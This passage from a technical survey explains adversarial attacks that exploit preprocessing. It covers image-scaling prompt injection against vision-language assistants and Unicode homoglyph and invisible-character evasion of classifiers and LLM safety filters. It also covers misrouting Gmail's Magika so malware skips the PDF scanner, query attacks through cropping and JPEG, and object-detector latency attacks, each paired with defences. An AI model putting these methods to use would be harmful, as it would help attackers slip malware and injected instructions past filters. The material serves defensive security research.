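The 2023 study by Quiring and colleagues tests for a repeating pattern instead. Altering every fourth pixel of a picture produces regular peaks in its frequency spectrum. When software scales from 1024 to 256 pixels, those peaks lie at multiples of 256 from the centre. The detector examines only those positions, since ordinary pictures can have peaks elsewhere. It found every attack that replaced the whole picture and 90% of those that changed only a small area. A second detector, which compares the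 pixels that the scaler reads with the clean ones around them, found at least three quarters of the small-area attacks. An attacker who knew about the detectors could defeat the frequency test but not the pixel comparison, so the study recommends using both.

Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, has a vision-language model read one large version of each picture and nine small ones, and rejects pictures whose text appears consistently only in the small ones. After one round of retraining to evade ScaleGuard, the attack succeeded in 42.5% of cases without the detector and 15.0% with it. ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 4%. It needs ten model queries per picture, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long that takes.

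**Refusing large pictures.** Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of scaling them. This removes the mismatch if the limit equals the model's input size. A looser limit only lowers the ratio. With a limit of 1024 pixels and a model that takes 256, the attacker still has a ratio of 4. The bank would have to reject every ordinary phone photograph or have its app shrink the picture before sending it. Shrinking the picture in the app can work even if a dishonest customer tampers with the app, because the server would store the same small picture that the network scores, and the clerk would see it too.

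**Showing the scaled picture.** Where scaling is unavoidable, Trail of Bits wants users to see what the model receives, including in command-line tools. A preview works against both kinds of hidden content without any knowledge of the attack, but only if somebody looks at it. Nobody will check a million training pictures or every image an agent processes while browsing. In the bank, the clerk may also be unable to read the card at 224 by 224 pixels, so she would need to see the original and scaled images side by side.

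Trail of Bits considers permissions the strongest protection for assistants that can act, and recommends that text in an image never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. In the calendar demonstration, the user could have stopped the email if the assistant had asked before sending it. Confirmation doesn't help when the attacker only wants a wrong answer, such as a summary that calls a forged invoice genuine, because there is no action for the user to confirm.

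## Text encoding, tokenizers and file-type routing

In an image-scaling attack, the clerk's screen and the bank's scaling software turn one file into two different pictures. Text and documents are open to the same kind of attack, because every program that opens them has its own rules for turning stored bytes into letters, pages or model inputs. If $b$ stands for the original bytes and $b'$ for the attacker's version, the attacker wants

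$$\text{show}(b') = \text{show}(b), \qquad \text{pre}(b') \neq \text{pre}(b)$$

where show is the program that presents the content to a person, such as a browser or a PDF viewer, and pre is the model's preprocessing. Security engineers call this mismatch parser disagreement (a parser is a program that interprets a data format). The two conditions set no limit on how many bytes the attacker may change.

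### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character in almost every script, covers well over 100,000 characters. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to misuse it:

- *Invisible characters* take up no space on the screen. They have ordinary uses. The zero-width non-joiner, for example, keeps apart two letters that a font would otherwise merge, as *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains.
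- *Homoglyphs* are different characters that look alike, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a".
- *Reordering codes* exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. An attacker can store "4321" with a code that makes the screen show "1234". In one test, the sentence on the screen was "Send money to account 1234", and the French translation named account 4321.
- *Deletions* consist of a letter followed by a backspace code. Both remain in the stored text, but the screen shows neither. Copying usually drops them, so the attacker has to send the bytes to the system directly.

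Criminals used such tricks before researchers tested them on machine learning models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) reports that in late 2018 the security firm Avanan found phishing emails that got past Office 365's checks because their malicious links contained zero-width characters.

### How a tokenizer splits the altered text

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and passes each piece's ID number to the model. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into several pieces. The vocabulary comes from training text and can reveal private information about that text.

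If "account" is normally a single token and an attacker puts a zero-width space after "acc", the tokenizer produces "acc", something for the invisible character, and "ount". This sequence probably never appeared in the model's training data. If the vocabulary lacks the invisible character, the tokenizer inserts a placeholder for unknown text. A homoglyph can turn a whole word into that placeholder or break it into fragments. When Boucher and colleagues typed "paypal" into Google Translate with a Cyrillic "a", the Russian translation changed from "PayPal" to the word for "father".

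Some models work on bytes and need no learned vocabulary. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores a Latin letter in one byte and a Cyrillic letter in two. Replacing one Latin "a" in "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" therefore lengthens the word from six bytes to seven and leaves five of the original bytes unchanged.

### Tests on translators and classifiers

Boucher and colleagues attacked eight systems using only their outputs. A genetic algorithm kept 32 candidate versions of each sentence and improved them over at most ten rounds. Each version could contain up to five changes, such as one invisible character or one homoglyph.

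One of the systems was Facebook's textual entailment model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each sentence, the attacker tried to force each of the three answers in turn and succeeded in up to 80.0% of cases. Unaltered sentences would score about 33%, because one of the three answers is correct. When the model's probabilities were hidden, the attack still succeeded in up to 79.6% of cases. Against a model that finds names in text, the attack succeeded in up to 90.2% of cases, but a single wrongly labelled piece of text counted as a success. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions cut the performance of IBM's toxic comment detector by up to 75%.

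Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's detector, the name finder or a model that recognizes emotions. Boucher and colleagues think the tokenizers probably discard these characters. So the attack's success can depend on preprocessing code outside the network.

The same mismatch affects search engines. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but none when the query also contained 250 invisible characters. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later manipulated results on both Google and Bing.

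Those tests are several years old, but some developers still don't clean their inputs. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered spam to phones running three filtering apps and also tested models they had trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of spam messages each one caught.

| Detector | Unaltered | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
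| Mezo (Android app) | 89.6 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 78.5 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| VeroSMS (iPhone app) | 79.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| BERT (own model) | 99.0 | 94.9 | 41.3 |
| fastText (own model) | 96.9 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| LSTM (own model) | 93.9 | 72.2 | 72.4 |

Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both kinds of phone. The sender's messaging app corrupted reordering codes, so attacks using them that work on the model in isolation never reach it by text message. For fastText and the LSTM, the type of attack made almost no difference, perhaps because both models treat any altered word as unknown.

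Retraining BERT on spam altered in all these ways raised its detection of homoglyph spam to 99.5%, but only to 79.7% when the training examples contained just inserted letters and invisible characters. Salman and colleagues also combined fastText, the LSTM and the original BERT, flagging a message if any of the three did. This caught 83.4% of homoglyph spam, but the models' false alarms also add up. Based on the error rates reported for each model, the combination would flag between 2.9% and 3.5% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.3% for BERT alone.

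These detectors differ in much more than their tokenizers. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models for *TokSuite* with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data, but different tokenizers. The test questions were easy, such as naming the capital of France. When the questions were written in decorative Unicode characters, such as circled letters, the model with GPT-2's tokenizer lost 60% of its accuracy on average. The model that reads bytes lost 58%, and the one with the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, lost only 9%.

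Byte-level models withstood the benchmark's variations better than most, but they have little advantage on circled letters, because a circled letter takes three bytes and none of them matches the original letter. XGLM's tokenizer first converts such characters to plain letters. The experiment used small models and didn't search for the most damaging version of each question, so a deliberate attack could do more harm.

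### Cleaning the text, and what it damages

XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, one of Unicode's standard normalization forms. NFKC replaces characters defined as variants of others, such as circled or full-width letters, with their plain equivalents. It does not change the Cyrillic "a" because that is a separate letter. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a homoglyph attack on a detector of machine-written text succeeded 41% of the time both before and after NFKC. *Data interference* (2025) reports that even in Unicode's extended Latin blocks, NFKC can normalize only 86 of the 711 characters.

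A defender therefore also needs a table of look-alikes and a rule for removing invisible characters, since NFKC leaves the zero-width ones in place. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this combination on detectors of machine-written text. Zero-width characters had caused one detector to wrongly flag 98.5% of human authors, so an attacker could use these characters to frame somebody. Cleaning reduced this rate to 1.0%. It restored 97% of the documents exactly, and the rest differed only because NFKC had changed characters that were in the original text.

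A longer table can reverse more homoglyph substitutions but also increase false positives. A table with 47 pairs reversed 61.8% of the substitutions, and Unicode's full list of confusable characters reversed 98.0%. But the full list didn't restore detection, and it made four of nine detectors wrongly flag more unaltered human-written texts. The list maps several characters to the same letter because it was designed for checking whether names look alike. It turns both the digit 1 and the capital I into a lowercase L, so "Invoice 101" becomes "lnvoice lOl".

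NFKC does similar damage on a smaller scale. It changes "10⁵" to "105" and "2½" to "21⁄2". Removing the zero-width non-joiner misspells many Persian words, and removing the zero-width joiner splits a family emoji into separate people. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would ruin a Russian text. A defender could restrict the replacement to words that mix the two alphabets, but that would miss an English "cop" spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters, which looks the same as сор, the Russian word for "litter". These errors do little harm in a spam filter, which can clean a copy and deliver the original, but a translator has to work from the cleaned text, so the wrong number may end up in a contract.

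Boucher and colleagues tried a more general defence that renders the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition, so the model receives only what a person would see. It stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. Recognition errors lowered the translation score on ordinary sentences by 6.2%.

The same encoding tricks can help text get past language models' safety filters, which is another reason to clean text before any component uses it.

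### How Gmail routes attachments

A mail service's security software and the recipient's computer may treat the same file differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Gmail, with the permission and help of its developers.

It is impractical for Gmail to run its most thorough scanners on every attachment. Gmail first compares each file with the signatures of known malware. Then one or more programs determine the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specializes in, say, PDFs or Windows programs. One of these programs is Magika, a neural network that recognizes 113 file types. It examines only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google reported that Magika identified file types 12% better than the earlier rules, and that 11% more files reached its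 specialized scanners for malicious documents.

If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF scanner may never receive it. The attacker then doesn't have to defeat the scanner, which was built to withstand malware authors. Magika's developers had said publicly that they didn't design it to resist attacks.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who already has working malware that the signature check doesn't recognize. Google had published Magika's weights, and the researchers sent several files through Gmail and confirmed that it used the same ones. Any outsider therefore had white-box access to one component of an otherwise closed system. The attacker could compute gradients and perfect a file offline without sending Gmail any suspicious queries, though few real attackers are known to have used gradients.

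The attack finds the bytes that most affect Magika's answer, tries other values for them and keeps the best. It alters only parts that the file doesn't need in order to work, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. On seven common formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

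The 90% rate is for Magika alone, and getting a malicious file through Gmail was harder. Gmail rejects files ending in ".exe" and seems to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, however Magika classifies it. To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues therefore took one malicious PDF, removed its extension and also altered it to mislead conventional file-type detectors. Gmail delivered it to a second account they owned. The PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22 could still open the file because Ubuntu determines file types differently from Gmail. On other systems, the recipient might have to restore the extension.

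This shows that the attack is possible, but one file is not enough to estimate how often it would work. Popular antivirus programs had failed to detect the PDF, and the written account of the test does not include a result for the same file with its extension removed and its bytes unaltered, so it is hard to tell how much the misrouting contributed.

### Why 13 bytes says little about difficulty

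Counting an attacker's changes makes sense for pictures and sentences, where a person would notice a large change. But nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, and Nasr and colleagues point out that altering 100 bytes of a file is no more obvious than altering 10. Even 1,000 changes don't hinder the attack if the malware still works. In most common binary formats, an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes among the first 2,048.

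The 13-byte count is also less impressive than it sounds. Thirteen bytes are about 0.0004% of a 3-megabyte file, but 0.8% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika examines. The attacker's main work is understanding the file format, getting past the other checks and persuading somebody to open a file without an extension. Byte counts are more useful for comparing defences against the same attack.

### A secret step in the preprocessing

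Gmail's simplest defence would be to use a privately retrained model instead of the published one. An attacker could then train a substitute on similar data and alter a file to fool it, hoping that the file also fools Gmail's model. With 10 changed bytes, this worked 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for an attacker who had the weights. An attacker who trained several substitutes and fooled them all with the same file could make up most of the difference. Secretly shifting the positions from which Magika takes its bytes also helped, but attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time once the attacker had trained enough substitutes.

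Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary files more. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% after training on attacks that changed 10 bytes, and to below 90% after training on 15-byte attacks. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time.

The defence Google deployed scrambles the input with a secret key. It divides the input's 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block. The network learns to recognize file types from the scrambled blocks. In standard AES, one full round spreads a one-byte change over four bytes, and two rounds spread it over all sixteen. More rounds would make the model harder to imitate, but they also destroy the patterns it needs, and accuracy dropped significantly as the number of rounds grew. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

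Nasr and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had 512 substitute models, each with its own key, and searched for changes that fooled all of them. The attack succeeded against the protected model 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes.

Comparing this 20% with the original 90% exaggerates the effect of the scrambling, because the first attacker had Gmail's weights and the second had neither the weights nor the key. A fairer comparison is with the attacks that used substitute models to overcome the other defences, and the scrambling does much better against these than those defences did. It doesn't protect against an attacker who obtains the model and its key, and attacking the deployed model directly works better than going through substitutes. Large numbers of random changes can still cause errors. The 20% is not an upper limit, because an attacker with 1,000 free bytes can change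 more than 50 of them.

Gmail's rule for files ending in ".pdf" suggests another defence, which is to reduce the effect of a single misclassification by Magika. A mail service could apply the same file-type checks as the common operating systems and send each attachment to every scanner that any of these checks indicates. An attacker who fooled every check would probably have a file that the recipient's computer couldn't open. The service would have to run more scans, and an attacker could still get the file opened by persuading the recipient to rename it.

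## Computing an attack through the preprocessing

Gmail scrambles Magika's input to hinder attackers, and ordinary preprocessing hinders them unintentionally. Cropping, scaling, rounding and JPEG compression discard part of the input, including part of any change an attacker has made. A perturbation that works on the model alone may therefore fail against the whole pipeline. An attacker who accounts for the preprocessing when computing the perturbation can often avoid most of this loss.

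### What a centre crop costs an attacker

Suppose a system receives pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 by 224. The crop removes a border 16 pixels wide, which contains 23.4% of the pixels. An attacker who doesn't know about the crop changes the border too.

In many query attacks, the attacker sees only the predicted class. HopSkipJump, a common attack of this kind, starts from a picture that the system already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while trying to keep the wrong answer. To choose a direction, it adds random noise $u_b$ to the current picture $B$ times and notes whether each copy gets a wrong answer ($\phi = 1$) or the right one ($\phi = -1$):

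$$\text{direction} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi\big(t(x+\alpha u_b)\big)\, u_b$$

Here $t$ is the preprocessing and $\alpha$ is the strength of the noise. On average, 23.4% of the noise's squared length falls on the border, where it can't affect the answer, but the estimate still includes it. If the final change is spread evenly over the picture, only $\sqrt{0.766} = 0.875$ of its length reaches the model, so the attacker needs a change about 14% larger.

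In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) tested four published query attacks on the image classifier ResNet-18, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and 5,000 queries per picture. Attackers unaware that the pictures were cropped before classification needed changes 8% to 16% larger. The table gives the average length of HopSkipJump's changes to the original pictures, using the best settings found in each case. Pixel values are between 0 and 1.

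| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Centre crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour scaling, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear scaling, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

With nearest-neighbour scaling, only 4.8% of the original pixels are used here. The same calculation as for the crop predicts a change 4.57 times as large, and $3.6 \times 4.57$ is 16.5, which matches the measured value.

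The abstract reports a larger loss of effectiveness, about sevenfold, based on an increase from 3.7 to 28.5. But the 28.5 comes from running HopSkipJump with its default settings. With tuning, the loss is about 4.5-fold. Even with up to 50,000 queries per picture, attackers unaware of the preprocessing never caught up with those who knew it.

### Two ways to use knowledge of the preprocessing

**The Bypassing Attack** suits cropping and scaling. The attacker shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 before sending it. The system's scaler leaves a picture of that size unchanged, so every query reaches the model intact. Once the attacker has a small adversarial picture $x_m'$, the remaining task is to find the smallest change to the original $x$ that produces it. Because scaling amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix $M$, there is a direct formula:

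$$x' = x + M^{+}\big(x_m' - Mx\big)$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which picks the smallest of all the changes that would work. An image-scaling attack solves nearly the same problem, but hides a completely different picture instead of a slightly altered copy.

**The Biased-Gradient Attack** targets preprocessing steps such as rounding and JPEG compression, whose output can take only certain values. The attacker runs each noisy copy through their own version of the preprocessing to see which part of the noise survives, and estimates the direction using only that part. They then use a smooth approximation of the preprocessing to convert the result into changes to the original pixels.

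Rounding can even help this attacker. With 4 bits there are 16 brightness levels, spaced 17 apart from 0 to 255. Changing a pixel from 103 to 109 has no effect, because both values round to 102. Changing it from 110 to 111 moves the rounded value from 102 to 119, so a change of 1 becomes a change of 17. This probably explains why the informed attacker needs a smaller change against 4-bit rounding (3.1) than against the model alone (3.6). Something similar may happen with JPEG, which also rounds.

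These results depend heavily on tuning. The informed attack on JPEG needs a change of 1.5 when tuned but 22.2 with default settings, which is more than a tuned attack needs without any knowledge of the compression. Knowing the preprocessing also helps less when several steps are combined. When Sitawarin and colleagues combined scaling, cropping and JPEG, a targeted attack with another algorithm needed an average change of 283.1 without knowledge of the preprocessing and 153.7 with it, compared with 19.1 for the model alone. So the abstract's claim that informed attacks work as well as attacks on the model alone holds for a crop or nearest-neighbour scaling, but not for this chain.

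### Finding out what the preprocessing is

An outsider must first discover the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking. They take two pictures that get different answers and keep reducing the differences between them. After about 40 queries, the pictures differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but still get different answers. Both are then so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change that reaches the model will give them the same answer.

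The attacker then guesses, for example, that the system keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker changes only pixels outside that area in both pictures. If the guess is right, the model receives the same inputs as before and the two answers stay different. If the system keeps a larger area, some of the changes reach the model and the answers will probably become the same. If it keeps a smaller area, the answers also stay different, so the attacker tries smaller sizes until the answers change. For JPEG, the attacker looks for pixel changes that disappear under the guessed quality setting.

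The test used other people's ImageNet classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ten chosen at random for each experiment. On average, it took 52 queries to find a centre crop and 70 to find a JPEG quality setting. Identifying an arbitrary resizing between 200 and 800 pixels took 632 queries, but only 49 when the attacker tried just the common sizes. These numbers are small next to 5,000 queries per picture, and the attacker has to identify the preprocessing only once per system. But the method can identify only preprocessing that is on the attacker's list. Sitawarin and colleagues ran only this first stage on hosted models. They ran the attacks on their own copy of ResNet-18.

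Knowing the preprocessing also lets an attacker mislead one system but not another. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) inferred how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 resize pictures and found that their methods differ greatly. Its attack searches for a picture that misleads a model after one kind of resizing but not after the other. Someone who checked a suspicious answer by showing the same picture to the other assistant might find nothing wrong.

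### Attacking the scaler and the model together

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz developed a related attack for scaling in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, before Sitawarin and colleagues. The attack draws random noise at the size of the scaled-down picture and projects it back onto the original, so the noise lands on pixels that the scaler uses. They tested it on ResNet-50, scaling pictures from 672 by 672 pixels to 224 by 224 with OpenCV's bilinear method, which uses one pixel in nine at this ratio.

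They divide the length of each change by the scaling ratio, here 3, because a given change is harder to see when the picture is larger. The table shows the median results for HopSkipJump after 20,000 queries. Multiplying by 3 gives the undivided lengths in the second column.

| Target and attack | Length divided by ratio | Full length | Success within a limit of 1.0 on the divided length |
|---|---|---|---|
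| Model alone | 0.94 | 0.94 | 53% |
| Scaler and model, unaware attack | 0.82 | 2.46 | 60% |
| Scaler and model, joint attack | 0.28 | 0.84 | 90% |
| Same, with median filter | 0.68 | 2.04 | 67% |

Measured by full length, the joint attack needs about as large a change as an attack on the model alone, much as Sitawarin and colleagues found, but it hides that change in a picture with nine times as many pixels. A bigger picture helps further. In a test with faces, the divided length fell from 3.58 for the attack on the model alone to 1.17 for the joint attack at a ratio of 3 and 0.70 at a ratio of 5.

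The attacker could also work in two stages, first finding a small adversarial picture and then hiding it with an ordinary image-scaling attack. But query attacks usually end very close to the decision boundary, so a slight error in the second stage can restore the correct answer. The joint attack with 5,000 queries did better than this two-stage attack with 20,000.

The median filter described earlier works well against image-scaling attacks because they need large changes to pixel values. Adversarial perturbations need only small changes, so the filter still leaves the attacker an advantage over attacking the model alone. For example, in a window with the values 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104, raising the median from 102 to 200 requires changing three of the five pixels by nearly 100 levels each, while raising it to 103 requires changing one pixel by one level.

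Three detectors from 2021 similarly failed because they look for traces of a hidden picture, and the perturbations were too small to leave any. Gao and colleagues count a defence as failed if attacking through the scaler still works better than attacking the model alone. Four of the five defences they tested fail by that standard, including the median filter, even though it more than doubles the size of the perturbation the attacker needs.

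The variant of this filter that withstood the attack copies random neighbouring pixels instead of taking a median. Averaged over the random choices, it gives every pixel equal weight, as area scaling does, so there are no neglected pixels in which to hide a change. Area scaling and Pillow's bilinear scaling also withstood the attack. These defences only remove the extra help an attacker gets from the scaler, so the network remains vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples.

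Gao and colleagues also attacked Tencent Cloud's image-recognition service with 100 pictures, using 3,000 queries per picture at a cost of $1.18 each. With the divided length limited to 2.0, the joint attack succeeded 51.7% of the time and the ordinary attack 21.8%. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, though a real service may not tolerate that many queries.

### Gradients through the preprocessing

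A white-box attacker can treat the preprocessing as an extra layer of the network and apply the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x f(t(x)) = J_t(x)^{T}\, \nabla f(t(x))$$

where $J_t$ contains the derivatives of the preprocessing. For a crop, the derivatives for the border pixels are zero, so the attack leaves those pixels alone. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated pictures, creates its attacks this way. The attack runs each detector's own preprocessing, which for some of them is the crop from 256 to 224.

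Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The chain rule then gives the attacker no direction at all. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solve this by running the real preprocessing forwards but replacing it with a differentiable function when computing the gradient. If the output closely resembles the input, as with JPEG, the replacement can simply be the identity:

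$$\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=t(x)}$$

Each step of the attack is slightly inaccurate, so it may need more steps. For transformations that change the picture more, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) trains a model to imitate the transformation and uses the model's derivatives.

Random preprocessing needs another technique, because a perturbation that works for one random choice may fail for the next. The attacker samples many transformations at each step and averages their gradients, which is known as expectation over transformation (EOT):

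$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that enlarges each picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a 331-by-331 canvas. There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position, and they considered an attack on a large number of them "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

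They also broke a set of five defences by Guo and colleagues that included cropping, reducing the number of brightness levels and JPEG compression. The best of these had kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests, but the attack reduced that to 0% too. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven seemed strong only because their gradients were missing or misleading, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partially.

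An attacker who is unsure of the preprocessing can likewise vary it during the attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) did this for systems that first find and crop the face. The perturbations then worked better against systems with other face detectors, but slightly worse against the detector the attacker had originally assumed.

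### Inputs that no signal could produce

Ignoring the preprocessing can also make a system look weaker than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network used at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where bent crystals steer stray particles out of the beam. Each crystal has to sit at a precise angle. Operators rotate it while two sensors record radiation losses, and the network classifies short windows of their signals to help the operators find the right angle. The paper uses the attack to find the most damaging noise that the sensors could plausibly produce, not to model a real attacker.

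Before a window reaches the network, software subtracts the mean of each signal, divides by its standard deviation and adds zeros at the front to reach a fixed length. A window with the values 2, 4 and 6 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the network receives −1, 0 and 1. A standard attack tool works on these numbers directly and might change the last one to 1.1. Their mean is then 0.033, but every normalized window has a mean of exactly 0, so no sensor reading could have produced them. Normalizing them again gives about −0.98, −0.03 and 1.02, which may no longer fool the network. Fink and colleagues prove that such impossible inputs exist arbitrarily close to any normalized window whose signals vary.

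They solve this by including normalization and padding in the calculation and perturbing the raw signals. They compared this with cruder attacks on 296 test windows, using the software packages Foolbox and ART. The table gives the percentage of windows for which the attack failed, first as the software reported it and then after checking each result on the real pipeline.

| Attack | Software | Reported | After checking |
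|---|---|---|---|
| Full preprocessing included | Foolbox | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Full preprocessing included | ART | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Mean and standard deviation held fixed | ART | 77.7 | 86.8 |
| Changes to the added zeros allowed | ART | 71.6 | 91.9 |
| Normalized values changed directly | Foolbox | 9.5 | 76.7 |

The last attack appears to break the network on more than 90% of windows, but most of its results are impossible in practice. For the attack that could change the added zeros, the reported figure is too pessimistic, and the checked figure is too optimistic because some of the attack's effort went into changes that don't count. The 76.7% is slightly below the 79.4% for the full method, perhaps because the check covers the padding and the size of the noise in each signal but not the assumption that most of the noise affects both sensors together.

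Fink and colleagues then retrained the network on adversarial examples that were consistent with the preprocessing. At the highest noise level, the share of windows on which the network withstood the attack rose from 39.2% to 57.8%, and accuracy on ordinary data rose from 93.9% to 94.3%. In another test, a single disturbance of a recording made the network miss the correct angle in a series of overlapping windows, which would be harder for an operator to dismiss than one stray error.

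### Testing the system that people use

A developer who adds JPEG compression and sees an existing attack fail has learned only that this attack wasn't computed through JPEG. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that operate a computer by choosing where to click. It tested its attack against compression and blurring, but warns that the results don't establish robustness to an attacker who accounts for these steps. The compression also lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), light compression weakened the attacks a little, but the benefit disappeared as compression increased.

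Athalye and colleagues therefore want every proposed defence tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Keeping the preprocessing secret gives little protection if an outsider can identify it in 50 queries. Random noise is more useful against outsiders. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which a little noise impeded every query attack then known, presumably because the model's answers near the decision boundary vary from one query to the next. But someone with the model's weights can average over the noise, so testing with only query attacks would make this defence look stronger than it is.

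In a sound test for the bank, the tester would compute the attack on the 4,000 by 3,000 photograph through decompression, rotation and scaling, then save the result as an ordinary file and upload it as a customer would. The attack should count as a success only if the decision changes after the upload, because saving the file can also remove part of the perturbation.

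## Object detectors: box filtering and tracking

An object detector, such as the one in a driverless car or a security camera, proposes thousands of boxes per picture, and its postprocessing discards nearly all of them. An attacker can try to make the postprocessing keep the wrong boxes, or make the detector propose so many that filtering them takes too long.

### How non-maximum suppression works

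For a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, the detector YOLOv5 always computes 25,200 candidate boxes. Each has a position, a size and a confidence that it contains a certain kind of object, such as a car. Several boxes usually surround the same car, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces them to one:

1. Discard every box whose confidence is below a threshold, commonly 0.25.
2. Sort the remaining boxes by confidence.
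3. Keep the first box and discard every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much.
4. Repeat step 3 with the next box still on the list, until none is left.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels, share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. With a typical limit of 0.45, NMS discards the one with the lower confidence score. If the shift is 5 pixels, the IoU is 0.33 and NMS keeps both boxes, which is correct if they mark two people standing close together.

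### Fake detections and delays

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that invent objects from attacks that slow the detector down. Daedalus (2021), in the first group, fills the output with false detections by raising the boxes' confidence and shrinking them so that they stop overlapping. If the two boxes in the example shrink to 2 by 2 pixels around their original centres, their IoU is 0 and NMS keeps both.

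In a delay attack, the extra boxes serve only to create work. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, computed a single perturbation that an attacker can add to every frame of a video. It minimizes

$$\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{count}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

The first term falls as more boxes reach the confidence threshold, the second falls as boxes shrink, and the third falls when the boxes around real objects stay closer to their original positions. When the third term was included, the phantom objects appeared mostly along the sides of the driving images, where there are few real objects.

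If no boxes overlap, NMS compares the first box with $n-1$ others, the second with $n-2$, and so on, for a total of $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. That is 5,050 comparisons for 101 boxes and about 180 million for 19,000. This growth is quadratic, not factorial as Shapira and colleagues describe it, because the comparisons from successive rounds are added rather than multiplied.

*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that NMS running time depends much more on how many boxes enter than on how many survive. On synthetic data, increasing the number of input boxes made NMS up to 20 times slower, while increasing the number of survivors from the same input only doubled the time. Common GPU versions calculate the overlap of every pair of boxes, including boxes they later discard. Overload therefore ignores the boxes' size and position and raises only their confidence, concentrating on areas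 of the image with few objects. It prepared 16 images in about three minutes, whereas Daedalus took 145 minutes for ten.

### Measured delays

An attack called Groundswell caused the rise from 101 to about 19,000 boxes on YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026). Phantom Sponges produced a similar rise on the same detector, from about 80 boxes to 19,200. The table gives the average processing time per picture for attacks on YOLOv5, including the time to run the network.

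| Attack | Hardware | Without attack (ms) | With attack (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | Nvidia Quadro T1000 | 24.7 | 62.2 |
| Groundswell | Desktop GPU | 15.2 | 41.4 |
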